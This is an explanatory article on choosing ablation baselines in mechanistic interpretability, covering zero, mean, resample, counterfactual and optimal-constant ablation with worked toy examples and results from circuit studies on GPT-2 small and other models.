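# Choosing an ablation baseline to fit the causal question, and checking circuit results under other baselines

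## Ablation, circuits and the values that replace an activation

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one part with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the result with the normal one. If the answer gets much worse, the part probably mattered. Ablation is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

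When ablation overwrites part of a model, that part still has to output something. The value put there is the baseline. Common baselines include a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, and the value from another sentence, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the baseline among the choices that experimenters often leave implicit, along with the metric and the set of inputs that supplies the replacement.

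### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

In between, the model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head moves information between positions: it matches a "query" vector from the current position against "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones, and the match determines how much of each position's "value" vector the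 head adds. An MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, made up of units called neurons) works on each position separately. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the update for one layer as a plain sum:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP block

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever an early head adds is still in the total when a late layer takes that total as input. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a communication channel that all components share. Components are usually said to "read from" the stream and "write to" it, which means only that they take the vector as input and add a vector to it.

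A model is therefore also a graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another wherever the output of the first forms part of the input of the second. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Li and Janson treat the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate edges and count 32,491 edges.

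A circuit is a subgraph claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers choose how fine-grained its nodes are. The models that Li and Subramani study, which have up to four billion parameters, contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for circuits among the neurons.

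### The IOI task and its ABC reference set

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%.

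Their circuit has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. It has three main groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and at what position. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

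Testing this account required switching off everything else in the model, using replacement values computed from a reference set of inputs. This reference set, called the ABC set, fills the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name, so there is no longer a single plausible answer.

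Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a head that signals duplicate names does so on all of them, and its average activation over those prompts would still contain the signal. An average over the ABC set avoids this because no name repeats in those prompts.

### What an ablation measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write ablation in the notation of causal inference:

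M(x | do(a = ã))

Here M is the model, x the input, a an internal activation and ã its replacement. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a to ã rather than selecting inputs on which a happens to equal ã. To carry it out, one computes the components in order up to the chosen one, replaces its activation with ã, and computes everything after it from the altered values. This ablates a node, so every later component receives ã. When one ablates a single edge instead, only one chosen recipient gets ã and the rest still get the original value.

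Researchers use this operation to test a circuit in two ways. They measure its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the remainder behaves like the full model. They measure its necessity by ablating the circuit itself and checking how much the behaviour suffers. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. Each is faithful by itself, but ablating only one does no harm. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where ablating all the name-mover heads together reduced the logit difference (defined just below) by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) therefore supports its faithfulness scores by checking that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys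 performance.

Both tests need a measure of performance. On the IOI task it is usually the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the wrong name

A positive logit difference means that the model favours the correct name, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, like this metric because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally and is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

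With everything outside it ablated, Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of that figure, which gives the 87% faithfulness that later papers cite. This is the circuit's score divided by the full model's. A second formula also subtracts the score of a model in which every component is ablated, written m(∅):

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) both use this form. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than the fully ablated one. The baseline now affects both m(∅) and the circuit's own score. If GPT-2 small scored −1 with everything ablated (an invented number), Wang and colleagues' measurements would give 90% instead of 87%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looks beyond the two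 names and compares all the output probabilities of the circuit with those of the full model. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they agree.

Necessity has a complication of its own, because removing any large piece of a model tends to hurt. Li and Subramani therefore ablate a random set of components as well, of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and define

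necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / normal accuracy

For example, suppose a model normally gets 90% of answers right, but only 80% with the random set ablated and 35% with the circuit ablated. The necessity is then 0.5. Both ablations still need a baseline. Li and Subramani use zeros for their main results and then repeat the experiments with means.

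### The baselines

The table below follows the notation of Li and Janson. A(x) is a component's value on input x. X and X′ are independent random draws from a set of inputs, E is the average over such draws, and π(x) is an input the experimenter has paired with x. M(X) is the full model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component's value replaced by the constant a, and L is a loss that measures the gap between the two outputs. The last column shows whether the ablation is total, meaning the replacement is statistically independent of x, or partial, meaning it depends on x.

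| Baseline | Value in place of A(x) | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | total |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | total |
| Resample | A(X′), for one random X′ | total |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | partial |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | total |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + random noise | partial |
| Optimal constant | the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | total |

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. Wang and colleagues decided against it because later components may depend on the average value as a fixed offset. Their results with zeros were also noisy. When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave the first token position unchanged, since it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so cannot distinguish one input from another.

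Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so two experiments described as "mean ablation" may remove quite different things. The mean over general text keeps little besides the component's usual level of activity, and removes the information that this prompt is about two people and a gift. The mean over the task's own prompts keeps that information, along with everything else the prompts have in common.

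Mean baselines also differ in how they treat token positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tests several baselines on GPT-2 small, pools all the token positions of 96 IOI prompts into one mean. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* computes a separate mean for each position from sums that do not appear in the evaluation, which keeps whatever is typical of that position. Wang and colleagues went further and took a separate mean for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

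Computing a separate mean for each position can go wrong when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

Resampling replaces the information about x with information about another prompt. The replacement is a value that the component actually takes, whereas a mean may fall between all such values. The result depends on which prompt is drawn, so one has to average over many draws. Li and Janson copy the other prompt's activations position by position, with padding where that prompt is too short. *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes a single activation from a random position in a random prompt, which also removes the positional information.

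With a counterfactual baseline, the researcher chooses the input that supplies the replacement activations. The replacement removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of question. Activations from an Italian translation of the original prompt change the language but keep the landmark.

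The partner input can be neutral between the answers or favour the wrong one. For IOI, Li and Janson replace the names with fresh random ones, so the replacement supports neither Mary nor John. Li and Subramani build their paired inputs for finding circuits by swapping the subject and the indirect object, which makes the other name correct. An activation from an input with swapped names removes the evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one.

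The counterfactual mean averages the activation over the counterfactual partners of all the prompts. Wang and colleagues' mean over the ABC set is an example. Like a single counterfactual, it removes the information that a name is repeated, but it does not copy the names from any one substitute sentence.

Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the original value, so how much information survives depends on how large the noise is. Experimenters usually add it to the embeddings of the important tokens, which also changes everything computed from those embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and on the IOI task they normally apply it to the second occurrence of the subject's name. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that this corruption is sometimes ineffective.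 A related procedure in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is a total ablation despite its similar name, because it replaces the original value with one drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the component's own mean and standard deviation.

The optimal constant is the fixed value that keeps the ablated model as close as possible to the full model. There is no formula for it, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about x, and they prove that no other total ablation of the same component does less damage by their measure. The mean is the optimal constant in some simple cases, such as when the loss is a squared distance and the later computation is linear in the component, with coefficients that are independent of the component's value.

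### Partial ablation and the two meanings of "resample"

A partial ablation can leave the model with information about the original input. The activation from an ABC partner comes from a sentence with the same template, place and object as the original, and any of these may help with the prediction. This is fine if the experimenter meant to hold them fixed, but the result then cannot show what the model would do without any of the component's information. Strictly speaking, Wang and colleagues' template means are also partial, because the inserted value depends on which template produced x and so still identifies the template.

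Researchers use "resample" for both total and partial ablations. Li and Janson use it for the activation from an independent random input, which is a total ablation, while Li and Subramani, in their appendix, use it for the activation from the counterfactual input paired with x, which is a partial one. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, the general technique of overwriting activations with those from a run on a different prompt, and Miller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. Readers therefore have to check where the other input came from. It is clearer to keep "resample" for the random draw and call the paired version "counterfactual".

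### A worked example

The differences are easy to calculate in a toy model. The model is given two names and predicts which is correct, and each is correct half the time. One head carries all the information, writing 5 when the first name is correct and 3 when the second is. Later layers subtract 4 from the head's output, and the result is the first name's logit minus the second's.

Without ablation, the first kind of prompt gives 5 − 4 = 1 in favour of the first name, and the second kind gives 3 − 4 = −1, which favours the second name. The correct name's logit is therefore ahead by 1 on both. When the correct name is ahead by d, the log loss (the penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer) is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.313 for d = 1.

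| Baseline | Value put in | Logit difference, first name correct | Logit difference, second name correct | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 5 or 3 | +1 | +1 | 0.313 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 | 2.018 |
| Mean over the task | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Resample | 5 or 3 at random | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | 0.813 |
| Opposite input | 3 or 5, reversed | −1 | −1 | 1.313 |

Replacing the activation with its mean, 4, makes the model put 50% on each name, with a loss of 0.693, as one would expect of a model that has lost its only source of information. The optimal constant is also 4, because any move away from 4 raises the loss on one kind of prompt more than it lowers it on the other.

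Zero tells the later layers nothing about which name is correct, since it is the same on every prompt. In that respect it is exactly like the mean. Yet the loss is almost three times as large. The trouble is in the "minus 4". On real prompts the head's strongest evidence for the second name is a 3, one unit below the midpoint. Zero is four units below it. The later layers have no way to register a zero as "no information", and it acts on them as evidence for the second name four times as strong as any the head normally gives. The model puts 98% on the second name regardless of the prompt. It is disastrously wrong on half of the prompts and nearly perfect on the other half. (Li and Janson's term for damage of this sort, where the replacement acts as false information about the input, is spoofing.)

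Using a mean does not by itself prevent this. If the head's average over general text were 1, replacing its activation with that mean would produce logit differences of −3 and +3 and a loss of 1.549, slightly below the loss from zero ablation. The two senses of "resample" also give different losses. A random draw gives 0.813, while the paired opposite input gives 1.313 because it favors the wrong name every time, whereas the random draw does so only half the time.

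The average logit difference alone does not show much of this, because it is 0 under zero ablation, task-mean ablation and random resampling. Adding zero-mean noise to the head's output leaves the average logit difference at 1, however large the noise, but still raises the loss.

The choice of prompts can also mislead. If the second name were correct in every test prompt, zero ablation would raise the logit difference from 1 to 4, and the model's only useful head would seem to reduce support for the right answer.

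## Why no replacement value is neutral

In the two-name example, zero was the same on every prompt and still did much more damage than the mean. It would be natural to conclude that zero was simply a poor choice, and that a better one would take away the head's information and have no other effect. A short argument suggests that no such value exists. It has three premises:

1. An ablation has to put some value in the component's place.
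2. Later layers process that value exactly as they would process a real activation.
3. No value amounts to "no information" for every later layer and every question.

If these premises are all true, an ablation measures the difference between the component's usual value and another value that the researcher chose, never the component's absence. Some of the premises are weaker than others, and anyone who believes in a single correct baseline will want to dispute the claim about "no information".

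### Something always takes the component's place

Deleting a component from a transformer, such as a head, is equivalent to zero ablation, so it doesn't avoid the choice of a replacement value. The residual stream is a sum, and removing a term from a sum is the same as setting that term to zero. This also applies to cutting an edge, because the recipient still needs an input, and that input is a sum with one term removed.

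Training a new model without the head would avoid the need for a replacement value. But the new model would learn a different way of doing the task, so its performance would reveal little about how the original model used the head.

### Later layers have no marker for a missing value

An ablation doesn't change the weights of the later layers, and nothing in the replacement vector marks it as a placeholder, so those layers apply the same arithmetic to it as to a real activation.

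The replacement value can also change the effect of components that the researcher didn't ablate. In Li and Janson's description of the transformer, the model divides the residual stream by its length before a head or an MLP block uses it. Suppose one head writes a 3 to one coordinate of the stream and another head writes a 4 to a different coordinate. The length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so later components receive 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher sets the 4 to zero, the length falls to 3, and the first head's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.

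The exception is that a replacement does no harm if it differs from the original only in ways that don't affect any later computation. But confirming this requires knowing what all the later components respond to, which is usually what the experiment was meant to find out.

### Zero, means and resampled values

The meaning of a zero activation depends on where a model keeps its constants, even though zero seems like the natural way to represent "nothing". In the two-name model, the head writes 5 or 3 and the later layers subtract 4. If we move the subtraction into the head, it writes +1 or −1 and the later layers subtract nothing. The two versions give identical answers to every prompt, and the head carries the same information in both. But zero ablation gives a loss of 2.018 in the original and 0.693 in the rewritten version. Mean ablation gives 0.693 in both, because the mean shifts with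 the activations.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far real activations are from zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) studied attention neurons, which are the individual numbers in a head's output before the model maps that output back into the residual stream. In RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words, most of these neurons had a roughly symmetrical distribution around zero, so zero and the mean are almost the same baseline for them. A minority did not, and one of the neurons they plotted had two peaks, neither at zero. The problem is worse for MLP neurons with the common ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero, because any such neuron that ever activates has a mean above zero.

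Mean ablation can cause problems for neurons whose activations have two peaks, because the mean can fall in the gap between them. This happened in the two-name example, where the mean was 4 but the head only ever wrote 3 or 5. It did no harm there because the later layers used the head's output in only one way. Suppose the model also has a component that responds to the output's distance from 4. That distance is 1 on every real prompt, but mean ablation makes it 0. The component has never received that value, so we can't predict how the rest of the model will respond. Using 3 or 5 instead would restore the usual distance but favour one of the names, so no constant is neutral for both uses.

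Resampling avoids impossible values, but the copied activation carries content from another prompt. In the two-name example, it supported the wrong name half the time.

Training can create a neutral value. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as carrying no information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then accurately measure the information a component supplies. This is a counterexample to the claim that no value can mean "no information", but retraining with dropout changes the model under study. It also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, since any of them might be missing, which makes behaviours harder to trace to particular parts. For models trained without dropout, the claim is plausible but nobody has proved it in general.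 It may fail for some components, especially those with a single simple use.

### The same problem in input attribution

Researchers met this difficulty earlier in input attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, contributed to a model's output. Li and Janson note that many of today's ablation baselines, including zeros, means, noise and resampled values, began there as ways to remove parts of the input.

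The baseline is easiest to see in integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. It compares the input x with a baseline input x′ and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where f is the model's output. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they explain a difference from the baseline and have no meaning without one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a near-zero output that conveys a complete absence of signal. For images this is usually a black picture.

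With a black (zero) baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that is black in the original picture, so that pixel gets no credit, however much the model relied on it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this among the disadvantages of a zero baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the baseline has to be a possible input, so the same value can stand for a missing feature or for a feature that really has that value. The paper calls zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

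More recent work still uses a baseline but no longer treats it as neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as the researcher's definition of what counts as absence, and warns that a mean can be very atypical even though it is often close to real data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system (a small chaotic model whose path loops around two lobes), makes a similar point about average states that never occur. It also describes having to name a baseline as an advantage, because naming it makes clear which question the attribution answers.

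### Deletion and spoofing

An ablation can do damage through false information in the replacement value, which Li and Janson call spoofing. It can also do damage through what they call deletion, the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used.

In the two-name example, replacing the activation with its mean caused only deletion, while replacing it with the activation from the opposite input also caused spoofing, because the model then processed one prompt as if it were the other. The difference between the two replacements can be far larger than it was there. In Li and Janson's illustration, the model always assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. Deletion alone would leave the probability split between the answers, but an activation from the other input makes the model assign probability 1 to the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

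Another form of spoofing occurs when the replacement conflicts with information in the intact components. Suppose a researcher ablates some heads by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with a different structure. At a given position, these heads now supply information about a verb while the rest of the model still carries information about a name. The model was never in this state during training, and its later activations may become incoherent.

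Li and Janson's circuit experiments give some evidence of such conflicts. They used the IOI task and the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the Greater-Than prompts share one template, so a random partner differs only in the event and the years. IOI prompts have several templates and may differ at almost every position. Li and Janson searched for good circuits under each baseline and measured their KL divergence from the full model. On Greater-Than, the divergence was 0.056 with resampling and 0.033 with means, while on IOI it was 1.779 with resampling and 0.264 with means. The tasks differ in other respects too, but a conflict between sentence structures would explain why resampling is so much worse on IOI.

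Spoofing can occur without an off-distribution activation, because a value copied from another prompt may be ordinary and still give later layers false information about the current prompt. An off-distribution value is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original.

### The case for an optimal constant

Li and Janson use the distinction to argue that one baseline does have a special status. They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without a given component, and they measure performance by closeness to the full model's output. To answer this question, the researcher may change the component's value but not the rest of the model. The new value must carry no information about the current input, which makes the ablation total. Because the question is how well the model *could* have done, the value should be the one that reduces performance least.

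In the notation of the table of baselines, any total ablation puts in a value A that is statistically independent of the input X, and its loss gap is

Δ(A) = E[L(M(X, A), M(X))]

The optimal constant a\* is the value of a that minimises

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

To prove that no total ablation has a gap smaller than g(a\*), suppose that A is random, as in resampling, and consider only the cases where it equals a particular value a. Because A is independent of X, these cases contain the same mix of inputs as any others, so their expected loss is g(a). The overall gap Δ(A) is therefore an average of g over the values of A. Every value of g is at least g(a\*), so the average is too, which gives Δ(A) ≥ g(a\*).

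The two-name example illustrates this, although its loss compares the model with the correct answers. Putting in 5 on every prompt gives an average loss of 0.813, and so does putting in 3. Resampling mixes these two values and cannot get the average loss below 0.813, while putting in 4 on every prompt gives 0.693.

All total ablations delete the same thing, namely everything the component conveys about the input. If zero does more damage than a\*, then, the excess cannot be due to deletion, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. They measured the size of the excess by ablating each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task:

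| Baseline | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing zero with the optimal constant removes nearly nine tenths of the damage seen under zero ablation. The optimal gap is provably no larger than the gaps of the other total ablations, so the finding is the size of the difference. If Li and Janson are right about the cause, most zero-ablation results on this task mainly measure spoofing.

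On average, counterfactual ablation does about eight times as much damage as the optimal constant. This is surprising because counterfactual ablation is only partial, so one would expect it to do less. Li and Janson take the result as further evidence of spoofing. For the median component, though, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, so the two baselines must be close for many components and very far apart for a few.

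The rank correlations measure how similarly the baselines rank the components by importance. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the standard because, where suitable pairs of prompts exist, it was the best of the earlier measures at avoiding conflicting information. The optimal constant agrees with it best. Zero ablation agrees with it much less, so zeros change which components appear important as well as how important they appear. But counterfactual ablation is itself a baseline, so agreement with it does not prove that a ranking is correct.

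Li and Janson also tested whole circuits, using a gradient-based search to find the best circuit of a given size under each baseline. On the IOI task, with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation also gave by far the lowest losses on Greater-Than.

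The choice of baseline also affected how circuits that researchers had found by hand compared with those found by search. Under the other baselines, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and losses that were 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the manual ones improved on them by only 29% and 42%. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuits contain most of the right parts, and that the older baselines made them look worse by filling the rest of the model with misleading values.

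Optimal ablation trains a separate constant for each ablated component. This gives the experimenter many numbers to adjust, and together they might make almost any circuit perform the task. Li and Janson checked this with random circuits. On IOI, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 under optimal ablation, against 0.176 for the searched circuit, so the constants cannot produce the behaviour by themselves. (To save computing time, Li and Janson trained the constants in this test for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but they say that longer training made little difference to the random circuits.) The constants did help the random circuits, however, which had a loss of 4.529 under mean ablation. Because good constants can help a wrong circuit as well as the right one, a low loss is stronger evidence for a circuit when random circuits of the same size do far worse.

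The optimal constant can lower a model's performance more than another ablation does. Li and Janson also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding Gaussian noise to the words for the subject reduced this to 12.3%. Replacing them with an optimal constant instead reduced it to 8.7%, a larger drop because noise is only a partial ablation.

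The choice also affected where the facts seemed to be located. Li and Janson restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the final word of the prompt, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. With the constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered only 1.7% on average. With noise, recovery varied less across layers. The highest recovery was 20.2%, and the groups around layers 15–23 recovered 7.0%.

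### Optimal for a loss, a dataset and a question

The optimal constant is still not neutral. Li and Janson call it canonical "in a certain sense", but they say there may be no rigorous way to show that any measure of importance is the correct one. They also say that using the optimal constant does not remove all spoofing. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, every value it could take may indicate a particular input, in which case no constant is a compromise between those inputs.

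Their proof holds for one question, and other questions need other values. If a head writes the same large vector on every prompt, and later layers cannot work without it, the optimal constant is that vector and the optimal gap is zero. This is correct if the question is whether the head distinguishes between inputs. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model can do without the head's output should use zeros, and may find that the model collapses. Someone studying how the model responds to evidence for the other name needs an activation that supplies that evidence, because the purpose of that ablation is to make the model treat one input as another.

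The optimal constant also depends on the prompts. Suppose the model is unchanged, but the first name in the two-name example is now correct in three quarters of the prompts. A constant a puts the first name ahead by a − 4 on every prompt. The log loss is lowest when the model gives the first name a probability of 75%, which requires a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. The optimal constant is therefore about 5.1.

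This value lies outside the observed values, 3 and 5, and is stronger evidence for the first name than the head ever produces. It carries no information about the individual prompt, as the definition requires, but it encodes the majority answer, which nothing else in the model did. The search for the best constant added that information from the dataset. On the original, evenly split prompts, the same constant gives a loss of 0.837, worse than the 0.813 from a random draw.

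Changing the loss changes the answer again. The calculation above scored the model against the correct names, while Li and Janson normally score it against the full model's output. One good reason for their choice is that a circuit scored against the correct answers can do better than the full model, so a search might leave out parts that the model uses but that make it less accurate on the task. The table below gives both losses for the lopsided prompts.

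| Value put in | Log loss against the correct names | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.018 | 1.898 |
| 4 (favours neither name) | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 4.47 (optimal against the full model) | 0.603 | 0.084 |
| 4.5 (mean) | 0.599 | 0.084 |
| 5 (most common value) | 0.563 | 0.116 |
| 5.10 (optimal against the correct names) | 0.562 | 0.128 |

The optimal constant against the full model's output is 4.47, almost equal to the mean. The value that was best against the correct names is now the worst in the table except for zero. Zero does badly on both measures, so not every baseline can be justified by choosing between these two losses.

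The result for 4 casts doubt on the idea that all excess loss is spoofing. When the replacement value is 4, the model gives each name 50%, as most people would expect of a model with no information about the names. Yet its loss is above the optimum by 0.131 when measured against the correct names and by 0.027 when measured against the full model. Li and Janson's definition would count that excess as spoofing. It is more natural to say that 4 provides no evidence either way, while the optimal constants provide a useful hint about the dataset.

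In real models the optimal constant also depends on what else the researcher has ablated. A value that works well while the rest of the network is intact may work badly once other components have been replaced, so every candidate circuit has its own set of optimal constants. Li and Janson therefore could not use optimal ablation with two popular search methods that compare many candidate circuits, because finding the constants for each circuit would take too long. The constants might also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Li and Janson think this unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads for IOI, so the possibility is hard to dismiss on that task.

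Optimal ablation is still very useful for showing that a component is not needed. If some constant leaves the model's output on a set of prompts almost unchanged, then the model does not need that component to distinguish between those prompts. A large gap under zero ablation does not show that the component is needed, because the zeros may have caused the gap.

### The most common value as a baseline

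Pochinkov and colleagues proposed a simpler candidate called peak ablation. To find a neuron's replacement value, they record its activations over a dataset, sort them into narrow bins, and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from that default when something relevant appears. A replacement far from the default should then add noise to the residual stream, causing damage beyond that from the missing information. This distinction between noise and missing information is close to the one between spoofing and deletion, except that it treats the neuron's usual state as carrying no information.

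That identification can fail because a value can do very little damage by being the right answer most of the time. In the lopsided version of the two-name example, the most common value is 5, which is what the head writes when the first name is correct. Its loss against the correct names is 0.563, almost as low as the optimum.

To compare the baselines, Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none remained. They tested two language models that predict the next word (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), RoBERTa, and the image classifier ViT. The text models ran on general text, and each experiment used three random selections of neurons. For resampling, they used activations from deliberately meaningless or machine-written inputs, such as random tokens, which is a harsher test than using another prompt from the same task. The table gives the cross-entropy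 loss for two of the models (lower is better).

| Baseline | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, 50% ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Peak | 2.35 | 6.45 | 5.00 | 13.53 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 6.87 | 5.19 | 13.31 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 6.75 | 5.33 | 12.99 |
| Random tokens | 4.71 | 7.25 | 7.85 | 11.32 |

Peak ablation did the least damage to Mistral at both levels, and to RoBERTa when half of the neurons were ablated. At 90%, RoBERTa's loss was lowest with activations from random tokens, which had been by far the worst of the four replacements at 50%. Zeros gave RoBERTa the highest accuracy at 90%, with 11.2% of tokens predicted correctly, compared with 7.6% for random tokens and 6.4% for peaks. In ViT, the differences between peaks, means and zeros were smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons.

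The similar results for peaks, means and zeros are unsurprising, since most of these neurons have both their average and their peak near zero. RoBERTa hardly works at 90% ablation, so the order of baselines there is weak evidence about models that still work. Even so, the order changed with the model, the share of neurons ablated and the measure of performance, so a researcher could not have known in advance which baseline would do the least damage.

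## Damage from the disturbance itself

Trying several baselines shows how much the damage depends on the replacement value, but part of the damage may come from disturbing the model at all. Replacing an activation moves the residual stream at one point in the network. The model may then do badly because the move is large, because later layers are sensitive to changes there, or because the move creates an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the model does not reach on ordinary inputs. An ablation can therefore hurt performance even if the removed content hardly mattered for the task. This can happen without spoofing, because the new state need not resemble evidence for a different input.

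### Ordinary values can combine into an unusual state

Individually ordinary values can combine into a state the model never reaches, for example when a resampled activation comes from a sentence with a different structure. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for experiments that replace some coordinates of an activation and keep the others.

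In their simplest example, a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc because it is √(0.81 + 0.81) ≈ 1.27 from the centre. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the model never produces the two together.

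Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because each coordinate in such a box can take any of its values regardless of the others. The proof shows only that some replacements leave the region. If activations are equally common everywhere in the disc, about 9.5% of random pairs produce a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues also looked for such divergence in Llama language models. They tested three interventions: adding the difference between two average activations, swapping a learned part of an activation between inputs, and replacing an activation with an approximate reconstruction. Each time, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

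### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when the later computation ignores it, but they stress that whether it does harm depends on the claim being made. If the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, changing them from (2, 3) to (100, −95) leaves its output the same. The change would still matter to a researcher studying how the layer uses the first coordinate.

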